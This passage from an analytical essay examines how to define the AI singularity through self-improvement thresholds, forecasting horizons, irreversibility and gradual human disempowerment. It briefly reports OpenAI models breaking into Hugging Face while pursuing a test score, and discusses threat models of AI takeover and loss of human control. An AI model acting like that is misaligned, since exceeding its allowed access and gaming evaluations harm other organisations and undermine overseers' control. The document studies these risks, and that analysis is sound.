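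The sevenfold figure compares two slopes, and a gentle first slope makes the second look steep. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that period, mainly through reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone relying on loss would have thought AI was barely improving during some of its fastest progress so far.

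Ord worries that the break in the graph may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Models also divide text into pieces in different ways, which can change the score.

If the break is real, it may have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described the model that arrived at the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people solved a problem, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power they could not exploit before. That would produce a steep fall for a while without any feedback loop, and gw calls this explanation the hypothesis to beat.

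The next year or so of data should help to decide between these accounts. If gw is right about the backlog, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has caught up. A loop, in which each model contributes more to the next, should keep the fall steep or make it steeper. Even a steep fall would show only that pretraining was improving quickly. Crediting AI with the improvement would also require records of who had the ideas and did the work.

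Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica describes two of them. Companies that had to stop at a certain loss would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A loss threshold might therefore halt one part of AI development while the self-improvement loop continued in another.

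### Thresholds that companies have written down

AI companies have had to turn these ideas into rules, because their safety policies require stronger precautions once a model can do enough AI research. They revise these policies often, and the wording here dates from spring 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for self-improvement. A model reached "High" if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. One sign of that was an agent better than human research scientists. The other was progress equal to a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months.

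Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its first threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The second was a dramatic acceleration, which the policy defined as two years of progress, at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, happening in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grew by an average factor of 35 a year. The second threshold was therefore 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold increase in a year.

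| Company | What AI can do | How fast progress goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Act as a mid-career engineer for every researcher; later, outdo human research scientists | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months |
| Anthropic | Replace an entry-level remote researcher | Twice the average pace of 2018 to 2024 |

These are more precise than anything in the philosophical literature, and both companies recognized that they needed tests of both ability and speed. An ability test can give a warning before anything has sped up. A speed test reacts later, but it detects acceleration that evaluations of single tasks would miss. It also counts acceleration that AI didn't cause. If a company bought ten times as many chips, it might pass a speed threshold without any automation. That is acceptable in a rule about precautions, but a definition of self-improvement should exclude such cases.

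The factors of two and five are choices about when to take care. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is not directly comparable with the company's factor of two, even though the estimate's confidence interval includes two. METR measured scores on clearly defined tasks against Anthropic's own earlier rate, while the policy uses effective computing power and compares it with an average that ends in 2024. A stated factor is of little use until everyone agrees on the scale and the starting date.

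### A model that cannot change itself

Riemer and Peter would say that none of this is self-improvement. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed once training ends. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July learned nothing from doing so. To get a more capable model, people have to start another training run, with new data that they have selected, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models help by generating training data and writing code for the systems around them, but reply that people start every such loop and that the models have only the goals people give them.

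Their facts about weights are correct for ordinary language models, but the definition they draw from them is too narrow. Good wrote of machines that design better machines, and in Chalmers's argument each AI creates the next as a separate system. Neither requires any machine to alter itself. Evolution likewise produced human intelligence without any animal rewriting its own genes. If one model designed and trained a better one, and that one did the same, AI would improve even though no model changed after its training ended.

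Frozen weights affect how fast AI could improve itself. A human researcher who learns something on Monday is better at the job on Tuesday. A model with fixed weights can keep notes, but any deeper improvement has to wait for the next training run, so the time between generations is likely to be weeks or months. An AI that learned continuously could make it much shorter. Frozen weights are therefore one reason why an intelligence explosion might be slow, though Riemer and Peter present them as a reason why there isn't one.

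In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, data contributed more than three times as much as model design to pretraining efficiency. If people still select the data, they control a large part of the self-improvement process, however much of the code AI writes. This could change quickly, since models already generate some of their successors' training data, and an outsider who counted only lines of code would not notice the change.

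The broader definition leaves one part of the objection unanswered, which is that people start every round. Progress could still be very rapid, because approving a training run may take an afternoon even if the run produces a model ten times better than the last. A person who only approves runs does almost none of the work and slows the loop very little, but can still refuse. Riemer and Peter are right that people had this power in July 2026, but they might not use it if a competitor could approve its own run the same afternoon.

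## When forecasting stops working

Some accounts of the singularity date it from when forecasting fails. In his 1993 essay, Vinge called it "a point where our old models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel it coming. They had once felt free to imagine the far future, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" because even their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable.

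### Vinge's argument

Set out in steps, the argument has two premises:

1. People cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do.
2. Once such minds exist, they will shape events.

It seems to follow that people cannot foresee events after that.

Vinge supported the first premise with an analogy. Other animals solve new problems little faster than natural selection does, while people can try out possibilities in their heads, often thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. By this analogy, some of their ideas would be beyond our understanding, however hard we tried.

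The analogy works only for minds that differ from ours in more than speed. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs very fast, from a strong form that he found hard to describe. He doubted that a dog could reach any human insight by thinking for a thousand years. People could in principle follow a merely fast mind by studying a record of its thoughts, though this might take centuries.

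### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Chess provides a better argument for the first premise. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a website about AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of a stronger player's moves.

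We can sometimes predict an outcome even when we can't predict the actions that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to guess either one's next move, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can be confident of the destination. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the general pattern, in which we become less confident of a sufficiently intelligent program's exact actions and more confident of the final outcome.

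The visitor needs to know that the driver wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. Surprising moves alone aren't enough to predict a win. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, points out that an opponent who moves at random is just as hard to predict, and that each baffling move makes the other player more confident of winning.

Chess also fixes the goal and limits the means. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows, as Arbital observes, that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Outside chess, a system may use means that nobody thought of, so knowing its goal helps in predicting the result it is aiming for but much less in predicting the side effects. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, someone who knew that they were trying to do well on a test could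 have expected a good score, but probably not a break-in at another company, which mattered far more to everyone else.

### The 1998 discussion

Hanson, the economist who divided history into growth modes, organized a discussion of Vinge's idea in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and then anyone could join a two-week debate on a mailing list, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge noticed that his critics usually doubted whether anyone could build a human-level machine. The commenters in this discussion mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

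Nick Bostrom objected that this is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody could know what would follow the singularity, however hard they tried. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to. Bostrom expected superintelligent beings to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that people would create these beings and could influence their values, so the creators' likely values would help predict what happened next. He expected one of a fairly small number of outcomes, each a world with as much as possible of whatever the winning value favoured.

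Knowing the general course of the future might not help much in practice. Bostrom conceded that people who knew the future would contain the greatest possible amount of pleasure might not be able to work out what physical arrangement would produce it, or imagine how it would feel. The machines' creators might also accidentally give them the wrong values.

Hanson rejected the goldfish analogy, arguing that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can. A being that can follow abstract explanations at all could learn the general nature of a much more capable mind, perhaps slowly and with help from others. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can foresee nothing. Hal Finney added in the open debate that even insects predict people tolerably well in the ways that matter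 to them. For example, a butterfly that avoids all large animals will usually be right to avoid humans.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He fell back on a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) replied that it was hard to object much to this. However, the milder claim doesn't give us a workable criterion for a singularity. Quantum mechanics was arguably qualitatively less understandable than earlier physics, but few people would say that a singularity happened in the 1920s.

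Vinge also explained that he used "singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and one needs a more complicated description. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. On that reading, people might eventually find the new description and start forecasting again.

### What greater minds would not control

The premise that greater minds will shape events holds only for events they can affect and have some reason to affect. Eclipses would stay predictable unless someone changed the Moon's orbit. If present physics is right, nothing could travel faster than light, so forecasters could still set some upper limits on what might happen.

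Some events may be impossible for any mind to predict. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of pinball. Each time the ball hits a bumper, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper. If people could measure the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre, and a superintelligence could measure it to the width of an atom, which is ten thousand times more precise, the superintelligence could predict only about six more bounces than people could. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, some authors infer from the complexity of the world that intelligence has limits.

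That objection to Vinge is weaker than it looks. A good pinball player keeps correcting the ball's path with the flippers, without predicting the whole path. A superintelligence could likewise control a great deal by reacting quickly.

Competition might make some behaviour predictable whatever goals the machines started with. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter expects that among competing software minds, those that seek more computing power will spread and the others will die out. A forecaster could then predict that the minds will compete for chips and energy without knowing which ones would win. This reasoning fails if one system has no rivals.

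Vinge's conclusion is therefore too general. Superhuman minds could make some questions impossible to answer while leaving others as easy as before, so one has to judge separately for each question whether forecasting still works.

### Measuring the horizon

A prediction horizon is how far ahead a given observer can forecast better than by guessing. To measure it, one chooses an observer, a kind of question and a number of years, and compares the observer's forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a coin toss or an assumption of no change. The comparison gives a skill score:

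skill = 1 − (error of the forecasts / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100 per cent, and one no better than the baseline has a skill of zero. The horizon is the longest span at which skill stays above zero.

Suppose a panel forecasts the answers to yes-or-no questions about technology, and the answer is yes half the time. The error of each forecast is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Always forecasting 50 per cent gives an error of 0.25. If the panel gives its favoured answers an 80 per cent chance and is right 80 per cent of the time, its average error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Its skill, the proportion by which it reduces the 0.25 error, is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36 per cent.

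The table shows the panel's results in a calm decade and a fast one, assuming the panel's stated probabilities always match how often it is right.

| Years ahead | Right, calm decade | Skill | Right, fast decade | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 64% | 80% | 36% |
| 2 | 85% | 49% | 65% | 9% |
| 5 | 70% | 16% | 50% | 0% |

In the fast decade, the panel's five-year forecasts are worthless, but its one-year forecasts are still useful. Its forecasting horizon has shrunk from at least five years to between two and five.

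A forecasting horizon can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. If it is eight years now and halves every year, it will still be just under three days after ten years. A usable criterion therefore needs a minimum horizon, and the right minimum depends on what the forecasts are for. A government that takes two years to pass and enforce a law might choose two years, because with a shorter horizon it couldn't foresee the conditions the law would apply to.

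For a failure of forecasting to count as a singularity, skill would have to fall across many questions that people used to forecast well. A short horizon is not enough by itself, since forecasters have never been much good at predicting share prices even a day ahead. Forecasting skill might also recover. If one superintelligent system took charge and kept the world exactly as its makers wanted it, forecasting might become easier than it is today. By this criterion, the singularity would then be over, even if the world were stranger than ever.

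Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contains the data for a rough test. It analyses a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, made forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year in advance. The skill scores below compare their median forecast with a baseline of no change.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
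| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Below zero |

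The forecasters did better than a baseline of no change on every question here except public concern, where their error was almost eight times the baseline's. But that baseline is easy to beat when most things are rising. The survey's starting figure for revenue was also out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual result than the median forecast.

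### Different observers, different horizons

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred the term "concept horizon" because a horizon depends on the observer. He thought the future had already become unpredictable for most people. An engineer who has tested an unreleased model may know what the public will be using next spring, so a singularity in this sense could begin for the public before it began for the engineer.

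A horizon also recedes as we approach it. Someone who can always forecast five years ahead can predict events up to 2031 in 2026 and up to 2036 in 2031, and never reaches a date when forecasting fails. If Vinge's wall stood in 2031, the same forecaster could predict five years ahead in 2026, but only two in 2029 and one in 2030. Researchers could therefore distinguish a wall from an ordinary horizon by repeatedly measuring how far ahead forecasts work, at least until the last year or so.

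Accurate forecasts of the approach to a singularity would not rule out a point beyond which forecasting fails. In 1998 Vinge suggested watching whether the builders of very large computer systems gave up deterministic programming for methods that resembled biology. If they did, he thought a singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, fit this well. His success shows that he could foresee some developments in 1998, but not whether anyone could predict what happens after a singularity.

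Hutter takes the differences between observers furthest, by imagining a society of software minds on ever faster computers, with ordinary humans watching from outside. At first the outsiders can record events and replay them slowly, but they fall further behind. If the software minds ran a thousand times faster than people, one day's recordings would take 2.7 years to watch. Eventually the outsiders could monitor only coarse physical properties, such as heat. The rest might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from it.

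If the insiders' surroundings speed up as much as their thoughts do, they might notice nothing unusual except that the world outside appears to slow down. An insider who could forecast five years ahead by the clocks inside would be forecasting less than two days ahead by ours. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. By the forecasting criterion, the same events would be a singularity only for the outsiders.

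His outsiders have to work out almost everything by watching. He accepts that insiders could explain themselves slowly enough for people to follow, but he expects this to stop working after a brief period. Outsiders might still be able to predict how much electricity the computers would need next year, long after they had lost track of what it was used for.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the AI forecasts of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

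| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
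| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Other forecasts held up better. Todd's own estimate that task length would reach six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, though his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

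All the misses in the table are in the same direction, which suggests a bias that people can correct. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too low, its owner can add two kilos, but no such correction would help if it sometimes read five kilos too low and sometimes five too high.

Forecasters with a skill score of zero may still have a correctable bias. Suppose the panel from the earlier example says 80 per cent but is right only 65 per cent of the time. Its average error is 0.65 × 0.2² + 0.35 × 0.8² = 0.25, the same as if it always said 50 per cent. If it said 65 per cent instead, its skill would rise to 9 per cent, even if it knew nothing more about technology.

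Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged benchmark scores, where going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. He reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts then became more accurate. That improvement would be expected if the problem was bias, but he assessed his own forecasts and had less than a year of results.

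Raising every forecast by the same proportion would not have worked in the survey that Epoch AI analysed. The forecast for Cybench was too low by a factor of 1.32. Applying that factor to the others would have raised the FrontierMath forecast, which was almost exactly right, from 40 to 53 per cent, and put SWE-bench Verified at an impossible 116 per cent. The misses in Todd's list are also less independent than they look. If most of them come from the acceleration that began in 2024, they should be counted as a single surprise.

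The best evidence of a real loss of predictability comes from mathematics. The survey that produced the date of 2054 questioned more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024. Twenty-one months later, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. Most of the researchers had not predicted this result, though it was less than two years away. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

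Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict this kind of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But one correct forecaster among many may just have been lucky. Todd's explanation of his own error is more useful. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Forecasters can now correct that assumption for mathematics, but they don't yet know whether it is also wrong for biology or engineering, where a new idea usually has to hold up in experiments too.

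## Changes that cannot be reversed

People who can no longer predict the future may still be able to change it. Another criterion dates the singularity from when they can no longer do either. This criterion follows Ulam's wording in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, where he wrote of a singularity beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

"Could not" might mean that people can't reverse a change or that they can't direct it. At a point of no return in the full sense, they can do neither. Once farming villages had grown too large to live by hunting, giving up farming would have meant starvation, but the villagers could still choose what to plant and whom to obey. A company whose only control over an AI system is an off switch can reverse the change but can't direct it.

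### Speed, surprise and size

Speed, surprise and size do not determine whether a change can be reversed. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one morning in September 1967. The change was fast, but the government had prepared for years and could have switched back. American sales of vinyl records began to recover around 2007 and kept rising for more than fifteen years. This surprised most of the music industry, which had given up on the format, but the change was slow, small and easy to reverse.

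The Dutch turned about 1,400 square kilometres of seabed into the province of Flevoland. The change was very large, but it took decades, followed a published plan and would be reversed by flooding if the pumps stopped. The extinction of the Pinta Island tortoise was irreversible, but it was slow and expected, and it changed few people's lives. Biologists found the last known one in 1971 and looked for a mate for decades before he died in 2012.

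### What an event horizon is

Altman borrowed a precise idea from physics when he wrote that we are "past the event horizon". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* explains that a black hole's event horizon is the boundary of the region from which light will never escape to the outside universe. Nothing else can escape either, because nothing travels faster than light. Whether light escapes depends on everything it meets later, so the horizon's position depends on the whole future, including matter that has not yet fallen in.

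*New theoretical approaches to black holes* (2008) gives the example of two shells of matter that collapse one after the other. After the first shell forms a black hole, the horizon stays the same size for a while, then starts to grow before the second shell reaches it. Some light just outside the old horizon would have escaped if the second shell had never come, but the second shell's gravity will trap it, so by definition that light was already inside the horizon.

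As in Bostrom's comparison, someone who crosses the horizon notices nothing, and no measurement of the immediate surroundings could locate it. Suppose a hollow shell of light with four billion times the Sun's mass collapses on an astronaut at its centre. The astronaut feels no gravity from the shell, and no warning can arrive before it because it moves at the speed of light. The black hole it forms will have a horizon with a radius of about 12 billion kilometres, which light takes 11 hours to cross. To escape, a signal from the astronaut must set out at least 11 hours before the shell shrinks to that radius. The shell then takes another 11 hours to reach the centre, so the astronaut is trapped for 22 hours before it arrives.

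A society could likewise pass a point of no return without noticing, long before the consequences arrived, and later events could determine where that point had been. But the physical definition depends on what light will actually do. If we applied it unchanged to history, a society that could have changed course but never chose to would count as trapped from the start. A historical definition has to consider what people could do. Unlike the astronaut, who can't invent a faster signal, people can add to their options, for example when a government negotiates a treaty or builds a backup system.

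Expecting a point of no return can also affect whether or when people reach it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological one. If enough of them strike, protest or pass laws, the technological singularity may never happen.

Physicists have also looked for a boundary that people could detect at the time. In 1994 Sean Hayward proposed one that a team of observers surrounding a black hole could locate by measuring how nearby light rays behave. The historical equivalent would be to test whether people can still reverse a change. Such a test could be useful, but a change that is reversible this year might not be next year.

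### Too late before anything happens

Suppose a boat is drifting towards a waterfall at two metres a second, and its crew needs 50 seconds to row to the bank. Their point of no return is 100 metres upstream of the waterfall. If they also need 30 seconds to agree on which bank to row for, that point is 160 metres upstream. Nothing in the water marks either place, and the boat is still floating normally when it passes them.

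Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, an essay from 2020, makes this argument about AI. He says the date that matters is when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That might come years before AI systems hold political power. He gives three examples:

- A laboratory has a superhuman AI system safely contained, but nobody knows how to give such systems acceptable goals, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger will soon release their own.
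- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing them down.
- AI-powered persuasion has made public debate so partisan that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

The contained system is the clearest case of irreversible change, provided that nobody finds a solution in time. The other two describe political defeats, which an accident or an election can reverse. Kokotajlo's definition also concerns only one group. If researchers who worry about AI lost their influence while voters or generals kept theirs, it would be too late for the researchers but not for humanity.

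Kokotajlo allows that influence might disappear over several years instead of on one day. Suppose the best available effort would cut the chance of disaster by 40 percentage points if made this year, and that this reduction shrinks by a fifth with each year of delay. The reduction drops below 20 points after four years, below 10 after seven and below 1 after seventeen, but it never reaches zero. Any of those years could be called the point of no return, depending on how much influence one thinks is worth having.

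### Losing influence without a decisive step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if AI improved slowly and no AI system sought power.

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than elections do. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and staffed the security forces, every government could be in that position.

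Suppose taxes on citizens' work bring in 80 per cent of a government's revenue. A strike by half the workers would cost it 40 per cent. If taxes on AI companies grew until citizens' work brought in only 5 per cent, the same strike would cost 2.5 per cent, and the government could wait it out even though citizens would still have the right to strike.

This outcome can arise without anyone choosing it. For example, a company lets an AI system pick its suppliers because the system is faster, competitors do the same to keep up, and students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Remedies can make things worse. If the government pays an income to people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on a government that no longer relies on them. They may still be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live well but decide less and less, and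 absolute disempowerment when they can no longer secure even basic needs.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes the loss of human influence as "effectively irreversible" because people would also lose the means of reversing it, such as strikes, tax revolts and the threat of revolution. The paper does not identify the tipping points, so it gives no date for a singularity. It suggests tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These measures could show that human influence was shrinking, but not whether people could still get it back.

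*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, predicts that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) also predicts that people will keep their votes, but argues that power will move elsewhere. It argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes a little less able to exercise that judgement, until people no longer know enough to contest a decision. The papers therefore disagree about whether votes would still change anything, and checking that elections still take place would not settle the disagreement.

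### Resistance, dependence and the cost of going back

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include many feedback loops that speed up disempowerment and none that slow it down. People rarely accept disruptive technology passively. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Countries also have different institutions, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge and sometimes reverse.

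That is a good reason to doubt a smooth worldwide slide, but the examples are only partly reassuring. The loom-breakers did not stop the looms. The screenwriters won some protections, but they had leverage because studios still needed scripts from people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work early, while people still have that leverage.

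Jedlička uses railway gauges as an example of lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to undo because everyone has built around it. But people can undo such a choice if they coordinate. In 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail on about 18,000 kilometres of track in roughly two days so that their trains could run on the rest of the network.

Another objection is that depending on something is different from being under its control. A city depends on its water supply but can still dismiss the manager of the waterworks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts the distinction but points out that an organisation with the legal right and physical means to switch a system off may still find this very difficult because it has no workable alternative. Backup systems, people who still have the relevant skills, and rehearsed procedures make it easier to switch the system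 off.

Reversibility therefore comes in degrees, measured by the time and cost of going back. If a hospital lets AI read all its scans but keeps its radiologists in practice, it could return to human readers within days. If its radiologists have retired, it would have to hire others, and if radiologists have retired at every hospital, the country would need about a decade to train new ones. Flevoland is near the irreversible end of this scale. The Dutch could stop the pumps tomorrow, but more than 400,000 people live there. A criterion based on irreversibility has to include a limit on how much people would pay to go back, because few changes besides cases like the tortoise are strictly impossible to reverse.

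### A new level of organisation

Some changes are hard to reverse because the parts can no longer live separately. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the cybernetician Valentin Turchin described evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which similar systems come under a new shared control mechanism and form a larger unit. Heylighen has applied this idea to humanity, with computer networks joining people and machines into a "global brain". This is one version of the phase-transition meaning in Sandberg's list.

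The origin of multicellular life is the best-known example. Its early stages are easy to reverse. In an experiment published in 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues repeatedly kept the yeast cells that sank fastest, and within about two months the yeast was growing in clusters. A change in one gene can produce such clusters, and undoing it gives single cells again. *Volvox*, a green alga, has gone further. Its body has about 2,000 small cells that swim and a handful of large ones that reproduce, and the swimming cells die without descendants.

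Returning to independent life is even harder for animal cells. A cancer cell escapes the body's control, but it usually dies with the body. One dog cancer has survived for thousands of years by spreading from dog to dog, though its cells still need a dog to live in.

A society can also meet one of the two conditions without the other. Most city dwellers would starve without the world economy, so if dependence were enough, the transition would already be well advanced. But Turchin's definition also requires an institution or machine that controls everyone, and none exists. Biologists might add that the larger unit should reproduce, as *Volvox* does, but there is only one world society and it has no offspring. The transition could reasonably be called complete when no person, company or country could leave the system and survive, and some mechanism within it regulated them all. The system might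 then steer itself better than humanity does now, even though people would no longer control it.

### Which decisions people could take back

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He rejects AI governing society, but distinguished that from AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing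 a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's report.

Amodei's distinction concerns who holds authority, not whether people could take a decision back. The table shows whether they could do so in his examples and in other kinds of delegation that Mills says he has discussed.

| What AI would do | How people could take it back | What could prevent them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive cars | Drive themselves | Few people learn to drive, and new cars have no steering wheels |
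| Design drugs | Give the next project to human chemists | Chemists lose their skills, and patients would wait longer |
| Write software | Maintain and rewrite the code themselves | Nobody understands the existing code |
| Operate weapons without human approval | Require approval again | Rivals keep their faster weapons |
| Direct research | Put human scientists back in charge | No scientist can follow the results |
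| Distribute income | Pass a law with different rules | Voters and officials depend on the system for their income |

Nothing in the table is irreversible from the start, and driving is probably the easiest to take back while most adults can still drive. Writing software is also an ordinary task, but it can become harder to take back than it looks, because engineers can do so only while enough of them understand the code. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its codebase in September. Letting an AI system distribute government benefits is closer to governing, but it might be easier to undo than handing over software if the law allowing it expired after two years and human officials were ready to take over.

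Withdrawing authority delegated to an AI also doesn't undo what the AI has already done. A government can take an autonomous weapon out of service the day after it fires on the wrong target, but it can't bring back the people the weapon killed.

AI research is a harder case because each round of delegation to AI can make the next harder to supervise. Amodei warned that if AI builds successive models too autonomously, their abilities could grow too fast for people to control or adapt to. A company could go back to an older model if it had kept the weights, but it would fall behind any competitor that kept using newer ones. Taking the work back from AI might then require an agreement between companies or governments, even though no single step had looked like giving up control.

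People also have to recognise when to use the power they have kept. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes another obstacle in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He says many in the industry expect AI to take control because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. If enough people believe AI control is inevitable, they may miss the last practical chance to withdraw while they still have every legal right to do so.

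## Drawing a line through a gradual change

Even if everyone agreed that the singularity begins when machines surpass the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and could measure this every day, they might still be unable to say when it began. Today is not in the singularity, and one day's progress is never enough to make the difference. So tomorrow is not in the singularity either, nor is the day after, and by the same reasoning no day ever will be.

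This is a case of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) reports that historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If we start from a day in a distant century when machines do all the research, and take away one day's progress at a time, we reach the absurd conclusion that the Romans lived in the singularity.

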